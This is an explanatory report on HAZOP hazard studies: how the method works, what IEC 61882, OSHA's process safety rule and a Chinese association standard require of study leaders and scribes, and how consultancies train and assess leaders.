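# Facilitator competence and the quality of HAZOP studies

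## How a HAZOP study works and what its leader and scribe do

A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study is a team search for ways a system could go wrong. A handful of people who know the system meet over days or weeks. They take the design one section at a time and ask how that section might depart from what its designer intended, what could cause the departure and what would follow. A leader plans the study and runs the meetings, and a scribe writes down what the team finds. The name includes "operability" because the team also looks for problems that hurt nobody, such as a spoiled batch or a line that keeps stopping.

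Chemical engineers devised the method for plants that move fluids through pipes, and engineers in other fields have since applied it to railways, medical devices, software and written procedures. The main international reference is IEC 61882, an application guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) is the British printing of the first edition, word for word. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the second edition, which replaced the first. Its foreword lists the significant changes as clearer terminology and a better case study of a written procedure, so the older text is still a fair description of the method.

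BSI lists among the method's limitations that success "depends greatly on the ability and experience of the study leader", and on the team's knowledge and the way its members interact. The foreword describes the committee's decisions as a consensus of opinion, so this statement reflects expert agreement, not measurement. It is still plausible, because the leader makes decisions at almost every step of the procedure, and several of them cannot be seen in the final report.

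### Origins at ICI

HAZOP comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company. In the 1960s, its managers used a questioning technique called "critical examination" to test their own decisions. In *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While credits Ken Gee, an ICI production manager, with applying it to the design of a new phenol plant. Kletz, the safety adviser whom people sometimes name as HAZOP's inventor, was by his own account too busy at the time and became its advocate later. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), the phenol team had three members and met three days a week for four months.

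Sources differ slightly on the dates. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the fully developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. Rausand (2005), in *HAZOP*, says ICI laid the basis in 1963. Outsiders learned of the method about ten years later. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* dates the first publication, by Lawley, to 1974. SCI reports that ICI tutors taught the first course outside the company that same year. The course filled up, as an explosion had recently wrecked the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough.

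### Before anyone meets

IEC 61882 divides a HAZOP study into four steps: definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up. The full team meets only for the examination, and by then the leader has already made many of the important decisions.

The definition phase starts when a manager decides that a project needs a study and appoints a leader. Together they set the system's boundaries and decide which connections to other systems to consider. They also agree whether the team should only find problems or also propose remedies. Crawley complains that projects too often ask the team to examine an extra item when the study opens. He wants the leader to settle the scope and terms of reference in detail beforehand.

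The leader then chooses the team. BSI recommends at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The team must include a designer, who explains how the system should respond, and a user, who explains how people will really operate it. Maintenance staff and specialists join as needed, sometimes for a single session. Gaps in the team's experience are hard to repair later. If nobody present has ever run the plant at night, for example, the team can only guess at the answers to questions about the night shift.

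During preparation, the leader collects the design representation, meaning the drawings, diagrams or descriptions that the team will examine. These are mainly piping and instrumentation diagrams for a chemical plant, and may be data flow or timing diagrams for a control system. The team considers only what appears on the representation, so if it is flawed or incomplete, the leader should have it corrected before the study begins.

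The representation must then be divided into parts, which process engineers usually call "nodes". Each part should be small enough for the team to state its design intent, the behaviour the designer wants from it. BSI advises small parts for complex or dangerous systems and larger ones elsewhere, to save time. Someone familiar with the design may mark the divisions, but the leader is responsible for the study plan that contains them.

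The standard's introductory example shows how this goes. Two pumps continuously carry materials A and B from their tanks into a reactor, where they combine to form a product C. A must always be in excess of B, or the reactor may explode. The part under examination is the line from tank A to the reactor, including pump A. Its design intent has four elements, which the 2016 edition renames "properties":

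- the material, A;
- the activity, transfer at a rate greater than that of B;
- the source, tank A;
- the destination, the reactor.

A leader could have drawn the boundary elsewhere, for instance around the tank and the line together, and this choice affects where in the study a problem is found. When the example's team asks about too much A, it finds that a road tanker could overfill the tank. The scribe comments that an examination of the tank would have found this anyway, which is true only if somebody does examine the tank. BSI concedes that the choice of properties is also somewhat subjective.

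### Guide words and the matrix

The team finds deviations from the design intent using guide words, which are short prompts that the leader applies to each property in turn. BSI lists seven basic guide words and four for time and sequence.

| Guide word | Meaning | In a chemical plant | In an electronic control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Complete negation of the intent | No flow | No data or control signal passes |
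| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data passes too fast |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data passes too slowly |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Impurities are present | A spurious signal is present |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Part of a fluid transfer takes place | The signal is incomplete |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Backward flow or reaction | Normally not relevant |
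| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | The wrong material moves | The signal is incorrect |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong by the clock | Cooling starts too soon or too late | The signal arrives too soon or too late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong place in a sequence | Mixing happens too soon or too late in the sequence | The signal arrives out of order |

The leader proposes the list of guide words and tests it against the system. A word that is too specific narrows the discussion, and one that is too general leaves it unfocused. The leader may add words to suit the system, but only before the examination starts.

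Guide words and properties form a matrix, with the words as rows and the properties as columns. Each cell is a question. NO against "transfer" means "What happens if A fails to move?", and OTHER THAN against "material" means "What happens if the tank holds something else?" The matrix below covers the example's seven basic guide words. The numbers refer to rows in the worksheet that BSI prints, and a dash marks a cell with no row.

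| | Material A | Transfer, faster than B | Source: tank A | Destination: reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| MORE | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| LESS | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| AS WELL AS | 7 | 8 | – | 9 |
| PART OF | – | – | – | – |
| REVERSE | – | 10 | – | – |
| OTHER THAN | 11 | – | – | 12 |

Twelve of the 28 cells have a row. The four timing words would add another 16 cells, all of them empty.

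Some empty cells are harmless, since not every combination of parameter and guide word makes sense. The second edition of the IEC standard gives the leader the job of judging which combinations apply, generally in advance, to make good use of the team's time. This can rule out most combinations. Crawley prints a matrix for oil-well drilling, drawn up after discussion with the client, that sets 15 parameters against seven guide words. It keeps 39 of the 105 cells, plus one with a question mark.

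He has also seen the opposite fault. In the 1980s, he writes, many leaders had only a few days' exposure to the method and applied every guide word to every parameter, even where the result was meaningless. Teams came to expect this and objected when a leader left something out. Going through every combination wastes the attention of tired people, but if a leader wrongly leaves one out, the team won't know that it missed a question.

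### The examination

In the meeting, the leader picks a part and marks it on the drawing, and somebody explains its design intent. The leader then chooses a property and a guide word, and the team considers whether the combination describes a credible deviation. If it does, the team works backwards to its causes and forwards to its consequences, then looks for safeguards that would prevent the deviation, reveal it or limit the harm. Finding a safeguard should not end the discussion. The leader sums up and the scribe records the discussion. The team repeats this for each guide word, property and part until it has covered the system. A leader may instead apply one guide word to all the properties before moving to the next word. BSI expects either order to give the same results in principle.

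The condensed rows below show what the questions produce for three guide words from the example. The initials identify the team member who takes on each action.

| Guide word and property | Possible causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO, material A (row 1) | Tank A is empty | No A reaches the reactor; explosion | None shown | Consider a low-level alarm on tank A and a trip that stops pump B (MG) |
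| NO, transfer (row 2) | Pump A has stopped, or the line has a blockage | Explosion | None shown | Measure the flow of A; add a low-flow alarm and a trip that stops pump B (JK) |
| AS WELL AS, destination (row 9) | A leaks from the line, a valve or a gland | Contamination outside; possible explosion | Accepted piping code | Put the flow sensor for the trip as close to the reactor as possible (DH) |
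| REVERSE, transfer (row 10) | Pressure in the reactor exceeds the pump's discharge pressure | Reaction material contaminates tank A | None shown | Consider a non-return valve in the line (MG) |

The two NO rows record different causes. An empty tank and a stopped pump both stop A from reaching the reactor, but a level alarm on the tank would not warn of a stopped pump. The team finds both causes because the leader applies "NO" to the material and to the activity separately.

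The trip in row 2 stops pump B when the flow of A falls too low. Row 9 covers a leak in the line near the reactor. A sensor near the tank would still register normal flow while A leaked onto the ground, so B would keep arriving. The team therefore moves the sensor. Three rows later, the guide word OTHER THAN, applied to the destination, leads the team to consider a complete fracture of the line, and they add that the trip must respond fast enough to prevent an explosion. If the leader had stopped the study after the NO rows, the trip would have lacked both corrections and the reactor could still have exploded.

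The leader therefore needs to know when to move on. Drawing on long practice, Crawley suggests that when a discussion is going nowhere, the leader can ask whether the team thinks the point has had enough attention and whether the scribe should note it. When people start repeating themselves, one of them can summarise the issue for the scribe in two sentences. He warns that mental fatigue can overtake a team in under five minutes, and says a leader who notices slow answers should stop, even halfway through a part. Rausand limits sessions to two hours.

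The leader also chooses how to word each question. Crawley thinks that chanting "no flow" does little for a team. He would ask what happens if a particular pump trips, then what happens if a particular valve closes, and only then what else could stop the flow. These questions all belong to one cell of the matrix, and a worksheet would show the same guide word however the leader asked.

### What the scribe writes down

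The scribe fills in a worksheet with columns much like those above, plus a reference number and the name of whoever must follow up. The qualifications needed are a matter for the standards and guides on competence, but the job clearly takes more than typing. Crawley remembers non-technical secretaries who took down the words without understanding the technology. Rausand recommends filling in the sheet on a computer connected to a projector, which lets people object to a wording while they still remember what they meant.

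At the end of the study, the team agrees a report or records why it could not agree. The manager must then make sure somebody acts on it, because the leader does not usually have that authority. Crawley and Tyler (2015) write in *HAZOP*, the third edition of a best-practice guide for the process industry, that the final records are the only evidence of the team's work. The leader should decide how much those records will show before the first session, when drawing up the study plan.

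Recording by exception means writing down only the hazards and operability problems, with their follow-up actions. Full recording means writing down the result of every combination of guide word and property, including those where the team found nothing. The introductory example uses recording by exception, so many cells in its matrix are blank.

One combination missing from the example worksheet is LATE applied to the transfer of A. If pump A starts after pump B, B reaches the reactor first, which breaks the rule that A must be in excess. BSI offers the worksheet as a simplified sample, so the committee is not at fault for the omission. In a real study, however, the same blank could mean that the team discussed a late start and judged it not credible, that the leader removed the timing words during preparation, or that nobody thought of it. An auditor reading the worksheet five years later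 could not tell which had happened.

Under full recording, each question gets a row, even if the entry is only "no credible cause". The entry shows that the team considered the question and gives later readers a claim to dispute. BSI therefore treats recording by exception as a minimum, to be used with care, and warns that it may lead a future team to repeat the same work.

The objection to full recording is that it produces too many entries. Applying eleven guide words to four properties makes 44 entries for one short pipe, so a plant with fifty such parts would need 2,200. A full record also doesn't prove that anyone thought hard, because "no credible cause" looks the same whether the team spent ten minutes on it or five seconds.

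### What makes a study good

Four qualities matter in judging whether a better leader produces a better study. Completeness is the share of the system's real hazards that the team finds. Correctness is whether the causes and consequences on the worksheet are true of the system. Depth is how far the team pursues each cause or consequence. Usability is whether someone who was not in the room could carry out the actions.

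A competent reader who has the drawings can judge three of these from the report. Depth and correctness often go together. Row 2 of the example gives "pump A stopped" as a cause of explosion but doesn't say why the pump stopped. The consequence is right if pump A alone tripped, but wrong if a power cut stopped both pumps, because B would stop arriving too. In row 11, where the tank holds the wrong material, the consequences are "unknown", and the team accepts this because each tanker is checked before it unloads. A reviewer might well want to reopen that decision.

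It is easiest to check whether the actions are usable. The action in row 1 specifies an alarm, a trip, a tank and the pump to stop, while one in row 12 amounts to "check piping design", so whoever receives it has to guess what to check for. An article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering suggests that entries should make clear what the item is, how it works or fails, when it is relevant and who is accountable. A scribe can check each entry against these points during the meeting.

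Completeness is the share of a plant's real hazards that the study finds, but the report gives only the number found. Suppose two teams each list 12 problems. If one plant has 15 real hazards and the other has 60, the first team found 80 per cent and the second found 20 per cent, yet the two reports could look equally thorough. The number of rows doesn't measure completeness either, because it rises when the leader divides the system into smaller parts and falls when the scribe merges entries that share a cause. Even a record with an entry in every cell covers only the cells the leader kept, for the parts shown on the drawings.

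Crawley offers a rough argument for optimism. Some problems come up under two different combinations of guide word and parameter, so a team has two chances to notice them. If it fails each time with probability F, it misses the problem altogether with probability F². With a one-in-five chance of failure each time, the chance of missing it both times is one in 25, which he calls unlikely but real.

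The arithmetic assumes that the two chances are independent, and his own examples show why they may not be. One concerns a spring-loaded valve on a refrigeration system, meant to let oil drain out and keep air from getting in. The spring pushed the valve shut harder than the process could push it open, so no oil could drain. A HAZOP study had missed this, and the symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve. A team working from that drawing would probably have missed the fault under every guide word. People learned of it because the valve did not work. An estimate of what a study missed has to come from outside its own report, either from a second team's study of the same system or from what later goes wrong.

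## What IEC 61882, regulators and industry guides ask of leaders and scribes

A finished report doesn't show what the team missed, so a manager who wants a thorough study has to judge the leader before it starts. IEC 61882 describes in fair detail what to look for in a leader and a scribe. US law sets one short condition about knowledge of the method, and a Chinese industry association has recently written an examination for leaders.

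### Who may lead

In the 2001 edition, BSI asks for a leader who is "trained and experienced in leading HAZOP studies" and not closely associated with the design team or the project. It also remarks that the leader should think logically and analytically. Almost everything else in the edition about the leader concerns the leader's tasks.

The first requirement is experience of leading studies, so a designer who has attended fifty without leading one does not meet it. Read strictly, it would stop anyone from leading a first study. BSI's list of roles has a leader, a scribe, a designer, a user, specialists and a maintainer, but no trainee leader, so each company has to decide how much supervised practice counts.

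BSI wants the scribe to have good technical knowledge of the subject but does not ask this of the leader. This seems odd, because the leader has to test the guide words against the system and check that the design intent is correct and complete. It is hard to see how someone who knows nothing about reactors could do either for a reactor. The omission can still be defended, since the designer, the user and the specialists bring technical knowledge, and a leader with strong views about the answers may stop asking questions.

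BSI gives no reason for the independence requirement, but two are plausible. A leader who helped design the line from tank A would tend to take its intent for granted, and a leader responsible for the project's schedule has a motive to finish early. The wording is loose enough that an engineer from another department of the same company might qualify, though perhaps not if both departments report to the same director. The project manager, who has the most to lose from an awkward finding, appoints the leader and provides the resources.

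### The leader's duties in the 2001 edition

Much of the leader's work comes before the first session. Under Clause 6.4, the leader obtains the information, converts it into a suitable format, and plans and arranges the sequence of meetings. The leader also sends the team a briefing package in advance, and BSI considers a physical inspection of the system desirable. The leader may arrange a search of databases for past incidents with the same or similar technology. BSI's decision to make this search optional is surprising, because searching is one of the few ways to identify a hazard that nobody on the team has encountered.

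A more demanding duty for the leader is to establish that the design intent is correct and complete enough for the study to proceed. BSI expects this even though verifying the design intent is formally outside a HAZOP study. According to Clause 4.3, most written intents describe basic functions under normal conditions and rarely mention abnormal events such as water hammer in a pipe or a voltage surge. They also leave out ageing, corrosion and erosion. For example, the design intent for the line from tank A covers a steady transfer of material but not start-up or a pipe wall that has thinned over ten years. The leader has to notice such omissions in a document somebody else wrote.

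BSI also asks for a written interpretation of every combination of guide word and property. If a combination has two sensible readings, the study plan should list both. For a process plant, AS WELL AS can mean that impurities are present or that another operation takes place at the same time. For the line from tank A, the first reading leads the team to ask about contaminated material, and the second might lead them to ask what happens if a road tanker refills the tank during the transfer. A leader who writes down only "impurities" leaves the second question out of the plan.

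During the sessions, the leader "has to ensure comprehensive coverage of the system under study". BSI also states that no technique can guarantee to identify every hazard. The leader can therefore only be responsible for covering the questions, which an auditor can check from a full record, and not for finding every hazard.

Under the clause on the examination, a session should begin with the leader, or a team member who knows the process, outlining the study plan, explaining the design representation and the guide words, and reviewing the known hazards and areas of concern. The leader and the team then decide the order of the examination together, and BSI notes that it depends partly on how much training the participants have had. BSI also makes the leader ultimately responsible for keeping sessions short enough, and far enough apart, for people to stay alert, but gives no maximum length.

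Under Clause 6.3, the leader is also responsible for communication between project management and the team, and for a system that passes on the results. The clause calls for a programme of activities that follows the project's milestones, so that people can carry out the recommendations in time. BSI thinks the best time for a study is just before the designers freeze the design, when moving the flow sensor nearer the reactor only requires a change to the drawing. Six months later, the same move might require cutting a pipe.

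### The scribe

In BSI's list of roles, the scribe documents the proceedings, including the hazards, problem areas, recommendations and follow-up actions, and helps the leader with planning and administration. In some cases, the leader may also act as scribe. The clause on documentation lists the scribe's qualifications as good technical knowledge of the subject, linguistic skills, and the ability to listen and pay attention to detail. BSI does not require the scribe to be independent, so a junior member of the design team could do the job.

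The recording rules show why the scribe needs technical knowledge. Every hazard and operating problem should have its own entry, even if an existing alarm or protective device already deals with it. Suppose the line from tank A already has a non-return valve, and the engineers agree within seconds that backward flow is not a concern. A scribe who only takes down conclusions would write nothing. The scribe should still record the backward flow, its cause and the valve, because a later team that wants to remove the valve needs to know what it was for.

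Each question the team puts off until after the meeting should also have an entry naming the person who must answer it. The report should list the team members present at each session, the revision number of every drawing, every part considered, and the reasons for leaving any part out. Without the revision numbers, nobody can tell whether the team examined the pipe as built or an earlier version of it.

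BSI prefers two people. It describes the leader as "preferably assisted" by a scribe, but doesn't explain when one person may do both jobs. A small study of a simple change seems the obvious candidate for combining them. A leader who is typing a consequence isn't watching the team, and may miss an operator's frown. Combining the roles also weakens checking. A separate scribe is a second technically competent person who can object if the leader's summary leaves something out. Without one, that check is left to the team, who may be looking at the drawing.

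### What changed in 2016

The second edition keeps the general statement about the leader. IEC's marked-up version, which shows changes from the 2001 text, still has "a trained and experienced study leader" who must ensure comprehensive coverage. In small edits around that phrase, "examination" becomes "study", and the scribe now records "pertinent data associated with identified risks", where the earlier text had only the hazards and disturbances themselves.

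*Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), by the process safety consultancy Primatech, sets passages from the two editions side by side and covers the later clauses, including the one on roles. The changes below concern the leader and the records.

| Subject | 2001 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's part in the sessions | "Conducts the study" | "Facilitates the study" |
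| Atmosphere | Positive thinking and frank discussion | Critical thinking in a frank and open atmosphere |
| Combinations of guide word and property | Leader suggests the guide words and their interpretations | Leader generally also decides in advance which combinations apply |
| Team | Generally at least four people, rarely more than seven | No numbers; all relevant areas of knowledge present; manager and leader ensure members are competent |
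| Activities missing from the drawings | Team does not consider them | Team may miss them; extra guide words and a final checklist partly fill the gap |
| Approval of the report | Team agrees the report, or records why it cannot | Leader and a management representative formally sign it off |
| Audit | Companies or regulators may audit personnel, preparation, records and follow-up | Clause deleted |

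Primatech thinks "facilitates" is a better description because the leader does not necessarily identify hazards. Several of the other changes add to the leader's power or workload, although the word suggests a lighter role. Primatech calls it standard practice for the leader to choose the combinations in advance, but wants the team to be able to suggest further interpretations. It adds that regulators in the United States expect participants to take part in every aspect of a study and may cite a company that excludes them from this step.

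According to the same passage on the new edition, a study's outputs now include a list of the guide words and properties the team used, along with the marked-up drawings. In BSI's example worksheet, nobody could tell why there was no row for a late start of pump A. With the 2016 list, an auditor could at least see whether the leader had kept LATE in the study, but not whether the team discussed it for that pump, unless the scribe used full recording.

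At the end of each part, the team now also considers attributes that few process drawings show, such as access, isolation, control, noise and lighting, and may look at the system as a whole. The committee suggests a "common sense check" with a checklist once the study is complete. These additions partly cover what the drawings leave out, but they depend on a leader who will start a new discussion when everyone thinks the part is finished.

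The deletion of the audit clause has the opposite effect. The 2001 clause was short and permissive and left the criteria to each company's procedures, but it named personnel as something an auditor might examine. Primatech finds the deletion defensible because an application guide may be the wrong place for audit requirements, but insists that companies should still audit their studies and notes that regulators in various jurisdictions require them to.

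The 2001 statement that success depends greatly on the leader and the team matters most here, and it has probably survived the revision. Primatech reports that the committee rewrote two other entries in the same list of limitations, and it mentions no change to this one. Primatech describes only "notable differences", so this is not proof, but removing such a sentence would have been notable.

Primatech calls the case study of a written procedure added in the new edition "problematic", because its worksheet confuses guide words with deviations and its properties are too general for procedures in the process industries. It prefers the batch example that the committee kept from 2001. If Primatech is right, a new leader who learned from the procedure example would pick up mistakes that the experts who approved the standard missed.

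No third edition has appeared. In spring 2026, IEC's web shop was still selling the 2016 text with no mention of a successor, and the standards seller Intertek Inform listed it as current. The committee had committed to keeping the contents unchanged until a "stability date" of 2020, after which it could confirm, withdraw, replace or amend the document.

### What the standard leaves open

The main clauses of BSI's 2001 edition do not specify training hours, a number of studies that a leader should have led, an examination, a certificate or a method for assessing leaders. Primatech mentions no such addition in the 2016 edition. The new text on competence concerns the team members, whom the manager assesses with the leader's help. The manager still has to judge the leader's competence, and a manager commissioning a first study may never have watched anyone lead one.

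Suppose two people apply to lead a HAZOP study of a small chemical plant. One took a four-day course last year and has led three studies of water treatment works. The other never took a course but has led sixty studies of refineries, the latest twelve years ago. The standard provides no way to rank them, or even to decide whether either counts as "trained and experienced".

Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because the committee wrote for many industries and a competence threshold that suits a refinery would be far too strict for a two-day study of an administrative form. BSI refers readers to more specific standards and guides for particular industries. Even so, two companies can both claim to follow IEC 61882 when one appoints a specialist with decades of practice and the other appoints whoever is available.

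IEC states in the foreword to IEC 61882 that it does not attest conformity and takes no responsibility for services that independent certification bodies carry out. A certificate in "HAZOP leadership to IEC 61882" therefore rests on the authority of the company that issued it and on that company's own criteria. BSI adds in its national foreword that compliance with a British Standard gives no immunity from legal obligations.

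### The legal minimum in the United States

In the US, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that use dangerous quantities of hazardous chemicals. Paragraph (e) requires a process hazard analysis (PHA). *Competence Requirements For Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Teams*, a paper for a conference of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, summarizes the paragraph's few conditions for the team. The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one employee on it must have experience and knowledge specific to the process, and one member must know the specific PHA method.

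These conditions apply to the team, and none of them mentions a leader. A team made up of the engineer who designed the unit, an operator who runs it and a safety officer who took a HAZOP course last month appears to meet them all. The engineer may then lead the study of his own design while the safety officer, the only member who knows the method, says little. Under the 2001 edition of IEC 61882, the engineer would fail as leader on independence and, unless he had led studies before, on experience.

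The conference paper proposes going further. It sets out criteria for choosing leaders and members that cover personal characteristics as well as technical ability, and describes ways to measure a team's performance and feed the results back. It argues that certifying leaders against a set of criteria is desirable because their role is so important and the quality of the analysis directly affects the level of risk. That effect on risk is very plausible, but it concerns PHA as a whole, and certification helps only if the criteria identify the people whose studies find more hazards.

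One objection to writing any of this into law is that a regulator can check a certificate much more easily than it can check skill. If the rule required a certificate, companies would send people to get one, and training providers would offer courses that nearly everybody passes. Under the present rule, an inspector has to question people to find out whether they were "knowledgeable". Few employers will be comfortable with this standard, because they learn whether they met it only after the inspector arrives.

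### China's examination for leaders

China first adopted IEC 61882 as AQ/T 3049—2013, a work safety standard in force since October 2013. It is a modified translation of the 2001 edition and keeps the clause on audit. A national standard with the same title, GB/T 35320-2017, followed. The "T" in each number means that the standard is recommended, so companies follow it voluntarily unless another rule or a contract requires it.

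The China Chemical Safety Association's *Technical ability evaluation specification of HAZOP leader* (2024) fills the gap that IEC's committee left. It took effect on 25 March 2024 and deals only with whether a person is fit to lead. It covers the basic conditions a candidate must meet, the general knowledge and professional skills required, the method of evaluation, the pass standard, and the weight of each component in the assessment. A mandatory appendix sets detailed rules for a practical test. A written examination could show that a candidate knows what PART OF means, but an assessor can see the skills described earlier, such as noticing that a team is tired or asking about a pump trip instead of "no flow", only when the candidate runs a session.

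This is an association's standard, not a law, so a company can ignore it. But a Chinese manager can use it to ask an applicant for something more definite than a list of past projects. In New Zealand's qualifications system, NZQA's *Lead a Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study in the workplace* similarly sets out what a person must demonstrate to earn credit for leading a study.

The table compares the documents on the points a manager would want settled.

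| Document | Standing | Knowledge and experience | Independence | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61882, 2001 edition | Recommendation | Leader trained and experienced in leading HAZOP studies; scribe with technical knowledge, language skills and attention to detail | Leader not closely associated with the design team or project | None specified; audit of personnel possible |
| IEC 61882, 2016 edition | Recommendation | Leader trained and experienced; manager and leader ensure the team's competence | Primatech reports no change | None specified; audit clause gone |
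| 29 CFR 1910.119(e) | US law | One team member knows the method; another condition covers knowledge of the process | No condition | No certificate; an inspector may question the employer |
| China Chemical Safety Association, 2024 | Voluntary association standard | Entry conditions, general knowledge and professional skills | No clause devoted to it | Assessment with a pass standard and a practical test |

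The document with legal force requires the least of the leader, and the most detailed test comes from a voluntary one. This is common in safety regulation, because a small plant must be able to satisfy a legal rule and an inspector must be able to enforce it, whereas an association can set a higher standard because missing it carries no legal penalty. The US rule requires neither independence nor an examination, and a manager who wants a leader who meets both requirements would have to combine IEC's text with the Chinese test.

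### What the documents are worth as evidence

All of these are statements of what experienced people believe. The consensus behind BSI's text still deserves some weight, because people who had sat through bad studies could have objected to the sentence about the leader, and the sentence was still approved. But they could all have been wrong in the same way, since they all had the same difficulty seeing what a study had missed. An expert may remember a lively, well-run session as a thorough one.

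National adoptions of IEC 61882 add little independent support for its requirements. Intertek Inform lists identical versions in Japan, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Australia, Poland and Germany, so a requirement that appears in all seven still reflects the opinion of one committee. Japan's JIS C 61882 is dated 2023, but it adopts a text published seven years earlier. China's 2013 version is a modified translation of the earlier edition and is hardly more independent.

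Consultancies also agree with the committee, and more emphatically. TÜV Rheinland Risktec's *The Leading Edge* warns that without a competent leader, a HAZOP can become chaotic, long and expensive, and fail to provide an adequate basis for later design decisions. It calls for leaders who understand risk management and can talk to specialists in process, chemical and instrument engineering, operations and human factors. The warning is plausible, but Risktec has a commercial interest in promoting it. It is also more about how a poor leader affects the meeting than about what the team misses.

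The standard also does not indicate how large the leader's effect is. BSI's sentence names the leader and the team together. Elsewhere, BSI states that the value of a study depends on the completeness, adequacy and accuracy of the design representation, and that success "strongly depends" on the alertness and concentration of the team members. BSI gives no weights to these four influences, so the standard would not help a company with money for one improvement choose between hiring a better leader, redrawing its out-of-date diagrams and halving the length of its sessions.

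The influences also overlap, which makes the sentence harder to test. The leader selects the team, has the drawings corrected and decides when to stop for the day, so part of the apparent effect of good drawings may be due to a good leader. A company that hires an excellent leader probably also keeps its drawings up to date, so if its studies find more problems, the leader may deserve little of the credit.

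The Chinese specification comes closest to providing a measurement, because its assessment gives each candidate a result. That result would be evidence about leaders if someone compared it with what the candidates' later studies found or missed. Until then, a pass shows only that a candidate satisfied examiners who relied on expert opinion about what a good leader does.

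## How HAZOP leaders are trained and judged competent

US law lets employers decide who can lead a study. When a company asked whether the leader needs formal training, OSHA (2001) answered that its standard does not require anyone on the team to take courses. To check a leader's understanding of the method, an inspector may interview people and look at training records, including those for on-the-job training.

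An engineer could pass that check by explaining every guide word and still let a forceful designer answer all the questions in a meeting. Employers who worry about this need a way to train people to lead meetings and to tell when they are ready. *Building Competency in Internal PHA/HAZOP Leaders* (Bridges, 2018) describes how the Process Improvement Institute (PII) does this for its clients. Bridges is president of PII, a US consultancy that runs courses for leaders and hires out experts.

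### From first course to sign-off

Bridges wants candidates to have an engineering degree. He accepts about ten years in an operating role instead, but expects such candidates to write weaker reports and understand less thermodynamics. All candidates first take three one-day courses, on process safety management, human factors and hazard analysis. They can then begin with reviews of small changes to a plant, such as a larger pump, before moving to studies of whole units and finally to revalidations, which update old studies.

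| | Small changes | Whole units and projects | Revalidations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 years, with 2 in operations or production engineering | 7 years, with 5 in those roles | 8 years, with 5 in those roles |
| Further courses | 2 days | 5 days (his appendix accepts 4) | 7 days, over four courses |
| Practice with a coach | 2–3 days, covering 4–8 changes | 1–3 weeks of meetings, plus 1–2 weeks of work afterwards | 1 week of meetings, plus about 1 week of work before and after |
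| Practice alone | 6 more reviews | 2–3 weeks of meetings | 1 revalidation |
| Sign-off | Expert reviews all the work | Expert judges meeting skills and reports | Expert judges meeting skills and reports |

A candidate who takes the levels in order spends ten days in class before qualifying to lead a study of a whole unit, and three to six weeks leading real meetings at that level with an expert in the room. These coached weeks provide the supervised practice that IEC 61882 leaves each company to arrange, and they let a beginner learn from a mistake before it leaves a gap in the report.

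Scribes take the same five-day course and receive the same coaching, and the expert may certify a person as a leader, a scribe or both. Bridges's minimum requirements for leaders do not mention independence from the design team, although IEC's standard does. The omission matters for in-house leaders, because someone with five years in a company's operations will know the plant well but may also be friends with the people who designed or run it.

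Bridges adds that "90% or more" of the leaders and scribes for hire appear unqualified by this standard. He doesn't say how many he assessed, or how, and his firm sells leader training. The standard also requires a training history that many good leaders may lack. Someone who has led sixty refinery studies but never had a coach would fail it. The figure could therefore be accurate and still be a poor measure of how many hazards these people miss.

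His advice on vetting a contractor is easier to use. He suggests an interview, a short test on a moderately complex scenario and observation during the first week of the study. His example scenario is gas blow-by. Liquid drains from a high-pressure vessel into a low-pressure tank, and if the level in the vessel falls too far, the gas above the liquid follows it out and may burst the tank. A weak leader might record "low level" and move on because the vessel itself is unharmed. A better one would also consider the tank downstream and ask whether its relief valve could handle the gas.

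### What an examination can measure

Bridges argues that examinations and case studies cannot fully measure a leader's competence, and that an expert has to watch the candidate work. This is plausible. An examiner can check that a candidate knows a team should not assume that safeguards work when it describes the worst consequence of a deviation. It is harder to test whether the candidate would challenge an operator who, in an example from TÜV Rheinland Risktec, says it is routine to run 300 metres in full protective equipment at 48°C to reach an emergency valve. A candidate who knows the textbook answer may still keep quiet, particularly if the operator is twenty years older and the team wants to finish.

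Bridges also prints the score sheet from a five-day course held in December 2014 for 19 employees of one company. It lists each trainee's exam mark and the instructors' ratings for technical knowledge, leading and scribing. He offers it as an example of how to score a class and does not compare the columns, so this report compares them below.

| Instructors' rating for leading | Trainees | Examination marks | Mean mark |
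|---|---|---|---|
| Okay | 4 | 86, 96, 96, 100 | 94.5 |
| Good | 9 | 88, 92, 92, 92, 96, 96, 96, 100, 100 | 94.7 |
| Very good | 4 | 96, 96, 96, 100 | 97.0 |
| Excellent | 2 | 88, 100 | 94.0 |

The groups' examination marks differ little. Under Bridges's minimum requirements, only trainees rated "very good" or "excellent" may go on to certification. If he means the rating for leading, six of the 19 qualify. Their mean mark is 96, against 94.6 for the other thirteen, and only two of the six are among the five trainees with full marks. A pass mark of 90 would have excluded one of the two trainees whom the instructors singled out for "strong leader potential" and passed three of the four they rated only okay.

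This is weak support for Bridges's argument, though. The sheet covers one small course, with only two people in the top group. The ratings are also the instructors' opinions after five days, and nobody checked them against studies the trainees later led.

The examination may have been too easy to separate the trainees, since every mark falls between 86 and 100. The marks barely follow the ratings for technical knowledge either. Trainees rated "excellent" and those rated "very good" both averaged 96, while those rated "good" averaged 93.8. Written tests are normally decent at measuring technical knowledge. If this one wasn't, its failure to pick out good leaders is stronger evidence against this test than against examinations in general.

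The ratings may not measure leading separately from technical knowledge and scribing. The six trainees rated "excellent" for technical knowledge are the same six rated "very good" or "excellent" for leading, and 17 of the 19 trainees have the same rating for scribing as for leading. Perhaps people who understand process plants well lead better and write better notes. But the instructors may also have formed one general impression of each person and used it for all three ratings.

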